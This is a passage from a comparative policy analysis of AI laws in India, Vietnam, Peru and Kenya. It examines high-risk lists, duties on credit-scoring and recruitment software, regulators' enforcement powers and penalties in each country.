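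A rejected borrower can complain to the bank and then, free of charge, to the RBI's ombudsman. But the ombudsman doesn't handle disputes about a lender's commercial judgement, and a bank would say that refusing a loan is a commercial judgement. The borrower would have a better chance if she could show that the bank broke a specific rule, for example by giving no reasons.

### How well the approach works

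Supporters of India's approach can point to Europe's delays. India had nothing to postpone, because it didn't set a date for high-risk duties before it had standards and inspectors. It also avoided overloading a new agency. The credit example supports the claim that existing regulators are useful, since the RBI supplies most of the protection there. The foetal-sex example is decent evidence that the approach fits Indian conditions.

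The evidence on speed is more mixed. MeitY turned its draft rules on synthetic media into binding ones in about four months, while Brazil's AI bill has been in Congress since 2023. But India moved quickly on online content, where the rules give officials more power, and hasn't produced a comparable rule on unfair decisions. Earlier copied laws suggested the same pattern.

The main argument against India's approach is that sector regulators cover only their sectors. The committee's examples of AI harm include a biased decision about someone's future employment. Yet its illustrative list of regulators covers banking, securities, insurance, telecoms, medical research and health, and neither that list nor its table of government agencies includes the labour ministry. A job applicant in Bengaluru who is wrongly rejected by recruitment software has no inspector to turn to, and the software's developer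 has no duty to test it. The EU's AI Act lists recruitment as high-risk, so an Indian copy would at least have placed a duty on the developer that the applicant could cite, though perhaps nobody would have enforced it.

Nobody knows how common such harms are in India. The committee proposed a national database where companies could report AI incidents without fear of penalties, and wanted to base risk rules on that evidence. This is a sensible way to avoid copying Europe's worries wholesale. But the database will tend to miss unfair scoring and hiring, because victims rarely recognise either and companies have little reason to look for them.

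### Towards a law after all

Within months, the government went from relying on existing law to considering a separate AI law. On 19 December 2025 it told the upper house of Parliament that India didn't need a single AI law at that stage (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026). By April officials expected the new coordinating group to push for one legal framework for all AI companies operating in India (Aryan, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, 2026). In July S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, who had signed the Guidelines' foreword, said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation" (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026).

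Press reports suggested that India might move closer to the European approach. *Government will bring risk framework and new law for AI companies* (Anshu, 2026) reported in June that a bill might reach Parliament within the year. A month later, *India plans new AI law* (Ojha, 2026) reported that the bill could include a risk framework binding on companies that launch AI services in India. Such a framework would impose the duty on developers that the Guidelines lack.

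On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days. It would cover safety, skills and limits on harm, but he still wanted a techno-legal approach with a large role for industry (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). Two weeks later he said that AI's risks had crossed a threshold that called for a law. By 6 December the paper still hadn't appeared, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, 2026, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*).

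The change of mind suggests that the government now considers existing law insufficient, but not that it has accepted the argument about lending and hiring. EconoTimes noted that Vaishnaw didn't explain what prompted the change. He named banking, finance and insurance among the sectors adopting AI quickly, but didn't propose any obligations for them. If the ministry is mainly worried about the most powerful models, it could write a law for their developers that does nothing about recruitment software.

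## Vietnam: a law in force that leaves key details to government

Vietnam already has a general AI law in force, while Brazil and India are still debating theirs. Nguyen Manh Hung, the minister of science and technology, presented the bill to the National Assembly's Standing Committee on 17 November 2025, according to The Hanoi Times' *Vietnam moves to ban harmful AI systems over safety risks*. The Assembly passed it 23 days later. Law 134/2025/QH15 took effect on 1 March 2026 and was the first comprehensive AI law in force in Southeast Asia, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026).

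Much of the National Assembly's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) resembles the EU's AI Act. It divides duties between providers and deployers, requires conformity assessment for high-risk systems, and defines an AI system in nearly the same OECD wording that the EU adapted. But the EU lists high-risk uses in the Act itself, while Vietnam leaves the list to the Prime Minister, so someone who read only the statute in March 2026 couldn't have known whether credit scoring was high-risk. About half of the law's 35 articles also require the government to supply details.

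### What the law settles itself

The law has three risk levels. A system is high-risk if it can cause significant damage to life, health, the rights and interests of people or organisations, or national and public interests, including national security. It is medium-risk if it can confuse or manipulate users who don't realise they are dealing with AI or its output. All other systems are low-risk. The law prohibits certain acts rather than having a separate level for banned systems.

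Vietnam's law does not apply to AI used exclusively for defence, security or cryptography. It doesn't define "security", and the police belong to the Ministry of Public Security, so officials could argue that a police face-recognition system falls outside the law.

Providers classify their own systems before putting them into service. Providers of medium- or high-risk systems must keep a file supporting the classification and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology through an online portal. This is stricter than Brazil's Senate text, which lets a company skip the first assessment. The weak point is the low-risk category, which requires no notification, so a provider that wrongly puts its system there may escape notice until somebody complains or something goes wrong. Inspectors who find a false declaration can demand a new classification or suspend the system.

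High-risk systems then go through a conformity assessment. An outside body that the state has registered or recognised must assess systems on a special certification list. Providers of other high-risk systems can do the assessment themselves or hire such a body. Either way, the assessor checks the system against duties on risk management, data quality, documentation, logs and human oversight. The law sensibly adds to the European model by promising small firms free sample documents and self-assessment tools, as well as help with the cost of assessment.

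When a serious incident occurs, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and tell the authorities. Deployers and users must record the incident and report it. The definition of a serious incident covers events likely to cause significant damage as well as those that do, so a near miss can count. The government relaxed the reporting deadlines in the final version of its implementing decree, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026).

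Vietnam is also stricter than the EU because it doesn't exempt old systems. Systems already running when the law took effect must comply by 1 March 2027, or by 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. They can keep running until then unless the authorities find a risk of serious damage. An old scoring model that the EU might exempt for years could face duties in Vietnam three months before the EU's high-risk duties begin.

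### The Prime Minister's list

The government issued Decree 142, the first detailed guidance on the law, on 30 April 2026, and it took effect the next day (Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026)). The decree made providers legally responsible for the accuracy of their classifications, according to the law firm VCI Legal. It also settled that a system is "high-risk" only if it is on the Prime Minister's list. That list didn't exist yet, so the law's strictest duties applied to no systems for the next three and a half months.

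The Ministry of Science and Technology opened a consultation on a draft list on 9 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Prime Minister issued Decision promulgating List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The Prime Minister issued the final version, Decision 33, on 30 June, and it took effect on 15 August. It covers 46 kinds of system in six sectors. Vietnam Briefing counts them as follows.

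| Sector | Systems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 31 | Highly autonomous driving, traffic signals, air traffic management |
| Ethnicity and religion | 7 | Ranking applications for ethnic policy benefits, classifying people by belief |
| Education | 3 | Automatic grading, monitoring pupils with eye tracking |
| Healthcare | 2 | Surgical robots |
| Banking | 2 | Automated lending, high-value electronic transactions |
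| Judicial proceedings | 1 | Large-scale biometric identification in public-interest civil cases |

Decision 33 also specifies whether each system needs outside certification or may be self-assessed. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) stresses that only listed systems carry the high-risk duties. Many are listed only if an organisation relies on the AI's output alone, without meaningful human review. This matches the minister's principle, reported by VietnamPlus, that AI is a support tool and humans must keep ultimate responsibility in critical social matters.

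The seven entries on ethnicity and religion show that the drafters did more than translate the EU's annex. Vietnam has government programmes for ethnic minorities, and a family could lose its benefits if software wrongly rejects its application. An official who lets software make such decisions without human involvement must now treat that software as high-risk.

No sector on Vietnam's list covers policing, and the list also omits recruitment software, which the EU's list includes. A job applicant in Ho Chi Minh City whom software wrongly rejects is therefore in much the same position as one in Bengaluru, even though Vietnam has an AI law and India does not.

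### A bank loan in Hanoi

Many Vietnamese banks already use AI for credit scoring and loan appraisal, according to VietnamPlus' *Central bank moves to tighten AI use in banking*. Decision 33 alone determines whether the strict duties apply to them. It provides the trigger, the first of the five links, which was missing until August.

Vietnam's high-risk list now covers AI used for credit scoring and automated lending decisions "without independent approval by credit officers", according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026). A bank can easily stay off the list with the same model by having an officer approve each decision. This wouldn't work in Europe, where systems that profile individuals can't be exempt.

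An officer's approval is a useful check if she reads the file and can overrule the score. If she handles several hundred applications a day, she will probably follow the score nearly every time, and a model that marks down certain neighbourhoods will do the same harm as before. A strict inspector could say that such approval isn't "independent", but someone would have to visit the bank and watch its officers work.

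The wording also leaves unclear whether an officer must approve refusals. It refers to granting credit and paying out loans, so a bank might argue that an officer needs to approve only the loans it makes and that software can reject all other applicants. Both banking entries deal with money leaving a bank without a human check. This suggests, though only by inference from the text, that the drafters worried more about fraud and bad loans than about unfair refusals.

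If the bank's system is on the list, its provider must manage risks and ensure the quality of the training data "within technical capabilities". Non-discrimination is among the law's general principles, but the article on high-risk systems doesn't require anyone to compare refusal rates between groups. The State Bank of Vietnam, the central bank, could add such a requirement. It was still drafting a circular on AI in banking in August, according to Vietstock's *Central bank enhances oversight of AI in banking operations* (2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) expected the circular to apply to credit information companies as well as banks, so it would cover firms that supply credit scores but don't lend.

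The law does fairly well at binding companies that Vietnam can reach. A foreign provider of a high-risk system needs a legal contact point in Vietnam, and if the system requires outside certification, the provider needs an authorised representative or a commercial presence there. The bank, as deployer, must compensate people for damage from a high-risk system even if everyone followed the rules. It can recover the money from its vendor only if the two have agreed to this. But the liability depends on the same list, so the officer's approval could free the bank from it too. A refused borrower would also still have to prove what damage the refusal caused her.

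Inspectors can demand the technical files, logs and training data they would need to find an unfair pattern. The Ministry of Science and Technology leads on AI, and other ministries and the central bank work with it in their own fields. However, the State Bank of Vietnam reports that the national AI strategy of August 2026 promotes automated credit scoring based on customer, open and third-party data. Officials who want banks to adopt these tools faster will find it harder to make a bank stop using one.

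The law also leaves fines to a government decree, and it is unclear whether the government has set any for the duties on high-risk systems. Decision 33 contains none, according to *Decision 33 High-Risk AI List*, a guide by the compliance software company AesirX. Decree 401, which takes effect on 22 December, allows fines of up to VND 200 million (roughly $7,600) in the digital technology industry. The examples in Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) include withholding data from an industry database and deliberately obstructing software research, which have little to do with unfair lending. Even if the same maximum applied to scoring models, a large bank could easily pay it.

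Authorities can still suspend a dangerous system, and courts can award damages. Nobody seems to have reported an enforcement case under the AI law yet. This is weak evidence of how the authorities will enforce it, since banks have until 2027 to comply.

The law entitles the borrower to public information about how a high-risk system works in general, but not to an explanation of why she was refused. She can complain to the authorities, but has no right under the law to contest the decision or have a person review it. She may do better under Vietnam's separate data protection law. Decree 330, issued in August, allows fines of up to VND 3 billion (about $114,000) for breaches, including violations of people's rights over their data, as Tilleke & Gibbins explain.

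### Whom the prohibitions protect

Two of the law's prohibitions clearly protect individuals. One bans using AI to imitate real people or events to deceive or manipulate others, and the other bans using it to exploit the vulnerabilities of groups such as children, elderly people, people with disabilities and ethnic minorities. Both resemble bans in the EU's AI Act. Mentioning ethnic minorities is a reasonable local addition, since some people in these groups speak little Vietnamese.

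A third prohibition mainly protects the state. It forbids creating or spreading fake content "capable of causing serious danger to national security, social order, and safety". This ban requires no actual harm, whereas the ban on deceptive imitation applies only if someone acts purposefully and systematically and causes serious harm to people's rights. An official can therefore act against a satirical video before it has harmed anybody, but a woman whose face appears in a single fraudulent clip may have to show that the fraud was systematic.

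Other prohibitions could serve either purpose. The bans on disabling human control and on removing AI labels help protect the public. But the law also prohibits using AI for any act that is already illegal, so all of Vietnam's restrictions on speech apply to AI use. These restrictions are growing. Decree 330 punishes the spread of "unlawful, false, or unverified information" online, and unverified information can be true. A separate decree in 2026 set fines of up to VND 50 million for social media users who share false information, according to VietnamPlus. In November the National Assembly's new data security law drew attention for banning the use of AI to manipulate information in ways that undermine national security or public order. VietNamNet's *Vietnam bans AI-driven information manipulation that threatens public safety* (2026) reports that the law takes effect in July 2027.

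The Ministry of Public Security, which proposed Decree 330, cited rising abuse when it argued for strict punishment of AI-made falsehoods (Việt Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026)). Some of that abuse is real, and fraud victims would benefit from a ban. But Vietnam has the same weakness as several of the NetzDG copies, in that it allows removal orders without independent review. The rules on fake content are the part of the AI law most likely to be distorted.

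Vietnam's law has no counterpart to the EU bans that restrain governments and employers. Its prohibited acts don't include social scoring, or emotion recognition at work or in schools. Classifying people by religion for administrative purposes is on the high-risk list, so an agency may do it if it meets the conditions.

The law does place some limits on the state. Agencies that run high-risk systems, or systems with significant effects on human rights, must write an impact assessment and publish all of it except state secrets, trade secrets and personal data. AI can't take over an official's authority to decide. These rules could help a family that loses a benefit because of a software error, but they are less useful to a critic of the government, because the agency can invoke state secrecy or the security exclusion.

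### Speed and discretion

Supporters of delegation can reasonably point to its speed. Vietnam went from a draft list to a final one in less than five months. The Prime Minister can add a newly discovered risk to it without waiting for the Assembly, and a state that already controls its ministries and banks closely can pass the instruction on quickly. The EU, by contrast, needed a new regulation and a parliamentary vote just to change the dates when its rules start to apply.

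The transport entries are probably the best evidence for this view. They cover systems whose failure can kill people, such as signalling, and the officials who run railways and airports already inspect equipment. Passengers and the government both want to prevent train crashes. If a new kind of autonomous vehicle turns out to be dangerous, Vietnam may well restrict it sooner than Europe would.

Progress has been slower on tasks harder than writing a list. The central bank's circular was unfinished five months after the law took effect, and the fines for high-risk breaches remain unclear. Training inspectors who can tell whether a credit-scoring model is unfair will take longer than adding credit scoring to a list.

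The opposing view is that delegation lets officials decide who is protected. In Europe, legislators put credit scoring on the list after a public debate, and the Commission can amend the list only under conditions set in the Act. Vietnam's law gives the Prime Minister criteria, including the effect on human rights, the sector and the number of users, but they are broad enough to justify almost any list, and the law provides no way to challenge an omission. Recruitment software is not on Vietnam's list, even though it affects many people and can damage their interests.

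Even after the list is finished, officials can reduce or waive a company's duties following a supervised trial, known as a regulatory sandbox. The ministry that supervises AI answers to a government that also wants AI to drive growth, and Vietnam has no independent regulator like the one Brazil has built for data protection. In a one-party state, newspapers or an opposition party are also less likely to embarrass a ministry into acting.

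Both views are partly right, and which one applies depends mostly on whose interests a rule threatens. Leaving details to the government works reasonably well when the state itself wants to prevent the harm, as with train crashes. It protects people poorly when prevention would cost banks money or limit the police. Unfair lending falls in between, because the government has no particular wish to see borrowers mistreated but strongly wants banks to automate.

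Dolowitz and Marsh would classify Vietnam's version of the high-risk list as emulation, because the drafters kept the idea of a high-risk category but changed how the state decides what belongs in it. This change fits Vietnam's constitution better than an EU-style independent supervisor would have, and it avoided the kind of mismatch that Kahn-Freund saw in Britain's 1971 Act. But Vietnam's version lacks the European list's limits on what officials can ignore.

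The first revision of Decision 33 will be better evidence of how delegation works than the original. If the Prime Minister adds recruitment to the list, or removes the exception for loans that a credit officer approves, delegation will have made it easier to protect people even when employers or banks object. The critics will have been right if the revision only shortens the list after companies complain.

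## Peru: a short law and its later regulation

Peru's Congress left even more to its government than Vietnam's National Assembly did. The Congreso de la República's *Ley 31814* (2023) consists of six principles and five articles. It promotes the use of AI, endorses a risk-based approach, and makes one government office responsible for both supervising and encouraging AI. But it doesn't specify which systems are risky, impose duties on companies, or set penalties. A bank with a credit-scoring model therefore didn't have to change anything when the law came into force in July 2023.

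The law required the government to write a regulation within 90 working days, but the government took more than two years. The Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros, the prime minister's office, published it on 9 September 2025 as *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* (2025). It took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Osterling. The regulation bans some uses of AI, classes others as high-risk, and sets duties for public bodies and companies. In *IA en el Perú*, a report for the digital rights group Hiperderecho, León Pacheco (2025) writes that the regulation follows the EU's approach to risk and that its drafters also studied Korea, China and Canada.

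### Banned and high-risk uses

The regulation bans systems meant to manipulate people's decisions, to kill without human supervision in civilian settings, or to predict from a personality profile that someone will commit a crime. It also bans inferring ethnicity, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data.

The regulation's ban on mass surveillance also has a wide gap, because it covers only surveillance that lacks a legal basis or has a disproportionate effect on fundamental rights. CELE, a centre for the study of free expression, warns in *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial en el Perú* (2026) that Peru's Congress has often authorised surveillance whose compatibility with human rights standards is doubtful. The ban on disproportionate effects offers some protection against such a law, but only if somebody enforces it.

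The ban on real-time biometric identification in public places has an exception for police, who can use the technology in preliminary investigations of a long list of crimes, from murder and extortion to illegal mining. The regulation doesn't require a judge's permission, and CELE fears that police could use the exception to identify people at protests.

The high-risk list covers:

- assessing people's credit, except to detect financial fraud
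- hiring, evaluating and dismissing workers, and setting their working conditions
- deciding who receives social programmes
- deciding who receives health services, and guiding diagnosis or treatment
- assessing children in education, unless the system only supplements a teacher's judgement
- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- managing critical assets in sectors such as energy, water and banking
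- any other use that threatens life, safety or fundamental rights and is either likely to cause discrimination or very hard for people to supervise

The list includes recruitment, which Vietnam's leaves out. Police and court systems don't have their own entries, so they would have to qualify under the last entry. The drafting is careless in places, with lettering that jumps from (b) to (e) and a clause on emotions that follows the medical records entry without a break. CELE says that the regulation doesn't expressly cover emotion inference at work, perhaps because the clause is easy to miss. The EU bans most such systems, whereas Peru allows them under conditions.

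### Duties and deadlines

The regulation binds "developers", who design, program or train a system, and "implementers", who use it in their operations. For high-risk systems, both must tell users in advance what the system is for and the kinds of decisions it can make. They must keep an up-to-date record of the system's data sources, its logic and its expected social effects. In fields such as finance and health, they must also have trained staff who can stop or overrule the system.

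Public bodies must assess a high-risk system's impact before they develop or introduce it, but the assessment is voluntary for companies. A company that does one must keep the results for at least three years, and the supervising office promotes awards for companies that do the assessment. Brazil's Senate text, by contrast, makes it compulsory for private developers and deployers. Peru also left out the EU's conformity assessment and its public database of high-risk systems.

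The bans have applied since January, but the main duties start in stages.

| From September | Companies | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Health, education, justice, security, economy and finance | National government, Congress, courts and autonomous constitutional bodies |
| 2027 | Transport, commerce and labour; small firms | Regional governments, public universities and state-owned companies |
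| 2028 | Production, agriculture, energy and mining; microenterprises | Larger municipalities |
| 2029 | All other uses | |

Smaller municipalities may decide whether to comply, depending on their resources, which is sensible in a country where some local governments have few staff. Digital Watch's *Latin American AI proposals draw on EU risk-based regulation* reports legal experts' concern that EU-style documentation and testing could strain both small companies and regulators. Peru's timetable gives the companies more time, but the regulator got no extra money because the decree requires public bodies to pay for everything out of their existing budgets.

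### Credit scoring in Lima

If a bank in Lima used software that gave lower scores to applicants from certain neighbourhoods, Peru's regulation would probably treat the software as high-risk, because it lists credit assessment as a high-risk use. Unlike Vietnam's rules, it has no explicit exception for loans that an officer approves. But the listing covers systems that "determine" a credit assessment, so the bank's lawyers could still argue that the software only advises the officer.

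Peruvian courts also have jurisdiction over the bank, which is bound as an implementer even if it bought the software. A foreign vendor counts as a developer but doesn't need a representative in Peru, so officials would probably have to get the vendor's documents through the bank.

Since 10 September 2026, banks in Peru have had to explain the main criteria behind any automated decision that affects human rights. This may not cover refused loans, because a bank could argue that nobody has a human right to a loan. If it does cover them, borrowers in Lima gained this protection more than a year before borrowers in Madrid will get the equivalent under the AI Act.

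Nothing clearly requires the bank to compare refusal rates between groups. The regulation directs companies to use good practices to find and reduce bias, but it doesn't specify a test. The borrower might get more help from the ban on systems that classify people, using any kind of data, if this contributes to discriminatory results that violate fundamental rights. Read literally, the ban makes an unfair scoring model illegal, however well the bank documents it. The borrower would still have to prove the discrimination, and the bank has no duty to produce the statistics she would need.

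### An office that can ask but not fine

The supervisor is the Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation, part of the prime minister's office. It can ask companies for information to check their compliance, send them recommendations or technical alerts, and issue binding interpretations of the rules. The regulation doesn't let the secretariat enter a bank, test its model or order it to stop using the software, and it doesn't specify any consequence for a company that ignores a request.

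The secretariat can't fine anyone either. If it finds a breach, it must tell "the competent authorities". Members of the public can also complain directly to the data protection authority, the cybercrime police or Indecopi, which handles consumer protection and competition. These bodies have enforcement powers, but only under their own laws. The data protection authority could penalise a bank for misusing an applicant's personal data, for example, but a bank that only failed to keep a record of its scoring model's logic has probably not broken data protection law, so a referral might result in no action.

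The fourth link is therefore weak, and the chain breaks at the fifth because the duties created by the regulation have no penalty of their own. Companies may not realise this, because the caption to *IA y regulación en Perú*, a newspaper column by Aynosa (2026), warns of fines and suspended operations. Neither the law nor the regulation provides for these penalties, so they would have to come from another statute.

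The penalty is missing because the 2023 law is so short. In Peru, only a rule with the rank of a statute can give an agency the power to punish, and Congress didn't give the secretariat that power. The ministers who wrote the regulation could therefore add duties but not fines. Chile's pending bill would classify AI systems by risk and place stricter duties on high-risk uses. Because it is a bill, legislators can set the duties, the fines and a supervisor's powers at the same time.

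Peru's banking supervisor, which the regulation doesn't name, might fill the gap for lenders by treating an undocumented scoring model as poor risk management under banking law. India's central bank provides most of a borrower's protection in roughly this way. A job applicant wrongly rejected by recruitment software has no comparable supervisor to turn to, and the duties on such software don't start until September 2027.

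One advantage of the lack of fines is that the regulation is harder to use against the government's critics. CELE considers the ban on manipulation so vague that it could cover targeted political advertising or a chatbot that promotes a point of view, but an official would have trouble punishing anyone under the regulation alone.

### The first year

Most of the visible activity has been within government. The government approved a national AI strategy, published on 1 May 2026, that applies to all public bodies and that companies may use as a reference (Andina, *Peru*, 2026). The regulation requires every public body it covers to adopt a policy on the safe and ethical use of AI. The tax authority, SUNAT (2026), approved its policy on 30 July, six weeks before the deadline. The public pension office, the ONP, has also approved one, according to a database at Uniandes, a Colombian university.

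The first deadline for companies passed on 10 September. Montezuma (2026), in *Tablero digital 2026*, described it as the first compulsory date for five key sectors, including finance. Morales Cáceres (2026), in *Las empresas en Perú frente a la IA*, expected companies' data protection officers to take on more of the work. These officers already know where a bank keeps its customers' data, but their data protection experience doesn't necessarily equip them to judge a statistical model.

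The secretariat was also supposed to issue ethical guidelines within 180 working days, a deadline that passed around June. There seems to be no public record that it has. *Estándares Éticos de la IA para el Gobierno Digital de Perú* (Gobierno del Perú, 2024) predates the regulation and covers the government's own systems. There also seems to be no record of staff assigned to supervise companies, or of officials stopping a system. Some of this work could have gone unreported, because an information request is only a letter to a company. Nobody can count registered systems, because the regulation only requires companies to keep their own records.

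The best-known dispute so far concerns Indecopi, one of the agencies that receive complaints. Indecopi has used AI in some investigations that can end in penalties, and in July a report from the prime minister's office reopened the argument over whether the law allows this. *Uso de IA en procesos sancionadores* (Rosales Diaz, 2026) reports that specialists disagree. A company that Indecopi fined for misusing AI could object that Indecopi misuses it too.

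### Does Peru lack oversight?

Anda Bologa, who studies technology policy at the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, thinks Peru has plenty of AI legislation but little means of carrying it out. She counts two AI laws and seventeen bills, and reports that analysts find Peru "lacks the oversight muscle" to keep its promises. Her article for the center is about Europe's influence and covers this in one sentence. She doesn't name the analysts or mention the September 2025 regulation.

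The regulation nevertheless supports her point about oversight. It gives the secretariat no power to fine and no new money, and other evidence suggests that the state was poorly prepared. The regulation relies on data governance officers to keep bias out of public bodies' AI systems, but León Pacheco reports that only 11 percent of ministries had such an officer in 2025. By July of that year, 96 of 378 public bodies hadn't opened an account on the national open data platform, which is much easier than auditing an algorithm. These figures concern how public bodies manage their own data, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the secretariat could supervise a bank.

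Bologa's description of Peru's laws as echoes of the European model needs more qualification. The 2023 law shares little with the AI Act beyond the idea of a risk-based approach. The regulation is much closer, but it is an incomplete transfer. In *Setting the standards for AI* (Mulrenan, 2026), Marc Rotenberg, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy in Washington, says that many countries, including Peru, have based laws on the AI Act. He lists independent supervisors and mandatory impact assessments among the common elements. But Peru's supervisor works for the prime minister, and companies there can skip the assessment. Lodge and James's objection that "incomplete" may just mean "failed" doesn't apply here, because anyone could see the missing parts on the day the government published the regulation.

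A defender of Peru's light approach could argue that a country needs an office and some working habits before it can enforce anything. On that view, the law may be more than isomorphic mimicry, which has the form of AI regulation but not the function. Brazil's data protection authority mostly gave advice for almost five years and later became much stronger. If Peru had given the secretariat a full set of European duties to enforce in 2023, it might well have been unable to do the work. In the meantime, officials at the tax authority and the pension office have had to think about how they use AI.

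This reply is plausible, but the Brazilian comparison only partly supports it. Brazil's data protection law provided for fines from the beginning, so its regulator needed staff and independence to use a power that already existed. Peru's law also didn't create a new office, because Congress added AI to the work of the secretariat that already ran the national digital transformation system. The new habits have appeared mainly in public bodies, so they are weak evidence of whether a bank will test its scoring model.

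The secretariat's annual report to a congressional committee, due each March, could provide better evidence. The 2027 report will be the first since the duties on lenders began. Under the regulation, the report has to cover only progress on AI services and national strategies, so legislators would have to ask how many companies the secretariat questioned, how many breaches it referred, and what the other authorities did about them. A single referral that led a lender to withdraw or correct a model would be good evidence for the light approach. If the secretariat can report only policies and training courses by September 2027, when the duties on recruitment software begin, the critics' case will be much stronger.

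Legislators have already proposed some fixes. One bill submitted to Congress would make breaches of the AI law and its regulation punishable under the rules for each sector. Another, by congresswoman Elizabeth Medina Hermosilla, would specify in the law itself which bodies it applies to, which only the regulation does now. The executive has also asked Congress for authority to legislate on digital governance, which it could use to add fines, though it hasn't said it would. Under any of these changes, the secretariat would still have to find engineers it can afford on its existing budget.

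## Kenya: a bill modelled on the EU act and stopped in committee

Kenya's AI bill would have given its regulator powers that Peru's regulator lacks, including the power to inspect and fine companies. A Senate committee rejected it in October 2026, partly because members considered the penalties too harsh. The bill borrowed the EU AI Act's risk levels but left the choice of which systems belong in each level to later regulations.

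Senator Karen Nyamu sponsored Senate Bill 4 of 2026, which was published on 19 February and had its first reading on 2 April (Parliament of Kenya, *Bill Digest*). The Senate's committee on information and communication technology then had 30 days to report, but news of its decision came only in mid-October. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the committee thought heavy fines, criminal liability and strict compliance duties would drive local developers out of a young market. On 4 December, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the committee had advised the Senate not to proceed and wanted AI legislation to wait for a national policy. The government was still preparing that policy in September (Kimaiyo, *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows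 growing capabilities*).

The full Senate could still disagree with its committee. Mzalendo's tracking page, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill*, lists the bill at second reading with no recorded vote. The law firm Bowmans explains in *Kenya* (2026) that the National Assembly, the other house, would also have to consider the bill because it concerns county governments.

### Four levels and no list

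Bowmans calls the bill "loosely modelled" on the AI Act. The Kenyan law firm Oraro has published the bill's clauses with comments, so the two texts can be compared closely.

| | EU AI Act | Kenya's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Banned systems | Nine practices | Those that pose "severe threats", for regulations to specify |
| High-risk systems | Listed uses, such as credit scoring | Whole sectors, such as finance, with details left to regulations |
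| High-risk duties | Mostly on the provider, with lighter ones for the deployer | One list for "a provider or deployer" |
| Register | Providers register their systems in an EU database | The Commissioner keeps a public register |
| Transparency | Chatbots, AI-generated content and a few other cases | Every AI system |
| Deepfakes | Labels, with lighter rules for satire; a ban on non-consensual intimate images | Consent and labels; prison for some harmful uses |
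| Highest penalty | A share of worldwide turnover for large companies | KSh 5 million (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both |

The bill did not specify which systems it would ban. The Cabinet Secretary, as Kenya calls a minister, would do so on the AI Commissioner's recommendation. Regulations could also set out when using a banned system would not be an offence, so a minister could ban live facial recognition and still protect the police from prosecution for using it.

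The bill describes high-risk systems in two ways that don't quite match. Its definition covers systems that pose significant risks to health, safety, fundamental rights or societal welfare, "as prescribed by regulations". A later clause covers systems used in critical sectors, including healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration. A bank's spam filter would hardly fit the definition, but the later clause would cover it because it is used in finance. The EU act avoids this problem by listing specific uses and exempting narrow procedural tasks.

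This transfer is incomplete, as a reader could have seen when the bill was published. Vietnam's law also left the list to the government, which produced one within months, but Kenya's bill set no deadline. *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, a policy brief from Strathmore University (Onyango, 2026), lists the missing timetable and the lack of standards for measuring risk among the bill's main problems.

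Some press coverage described a more detailed bill than the one Nyamu published. TechCabal's *Kenya's AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* lists government social scoring among the banned uses, and Ngugi mentions fines based on turnover and a separate AI Authority. None of these three provisions appears in the published clauses. Some businesses may therefore have objected to rules that the bill didn't contain.

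### The AI Commissioner

The bill would create an independent Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner. The Public Service Commission would interview candidates in public and nominate three, and the President would appoint one with Parliament's approval. The President could remove the Commissioner only on listed grounds, but those include "incompetence", and the recommendation to remove would come through a minister.

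The Commissioner could enter premises on reasonable notice, inspect systems and data, summon witnesses, demand documents and issue enforcement notices. The office could also impose administrative fines, but regulations would have to set the amounts. These powers resemble those of a European market surveillance authority and would provide most of the fourth link, the legal power to check.

The drafters seem to have adapted the clauses on the office from Kenya's Data Protection Act, since one refers by mistake to "the Data Commissioner" and, as Oraro notes, the qualifications match those for the data protection commissioner. If so, Nyamu's bill combined European risk levels with an institution that Kenya had already tried. That was a sensible choice because the data protection office opened quickly and has handled thousands of complaints.

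The public register was less well designed. It would cover high-risk systems, including those that county governments use, so a journalist could check whether a county hospital used AI to sort patients. But unlike the EU Act, the bill doesn't expressly require companies to register their systems, so the Commissioner would have to compile the register from inspections, complaints and the annual reports that high-risk providers must submit. A provider that decided its system wasn't high-risk would send no report.

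Funding was another weakness. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Latif, 2026), a legal analysis from the University of Nairobi, calls it "entirely inadequate". The office would have to audit systems across the whole economy, run test schemes for new products, investigate complaints and teach the public about AI. It would depend on whatever the National Assembly allocated, plus grants and gifts. The funding clause doesn't exclude gifts from companies the office would regulate.

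### Duties at every level of risk

The EU sorts AI systems by risk so that it can leave most of them unregulated. Kenya's bill would require every provider and deployer to tell users and affected people about a system's purpose and limits, how far it automates decisions, and what the company has done about bias. Bowmans points out that this requirement applies "regardless of risk level" and considers it arguably disproportionate.

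Under the bill, a shop in Kisumu that used AI to sort its stock photographs would have to explain how it ensured fairness. If it didn't, its owner could face a fine of up to KSh 1 million or six months in prison. The EU Act's transparency duties also apply to systems below the high-risk level, but only in cases such as chatbots and deepfakes.

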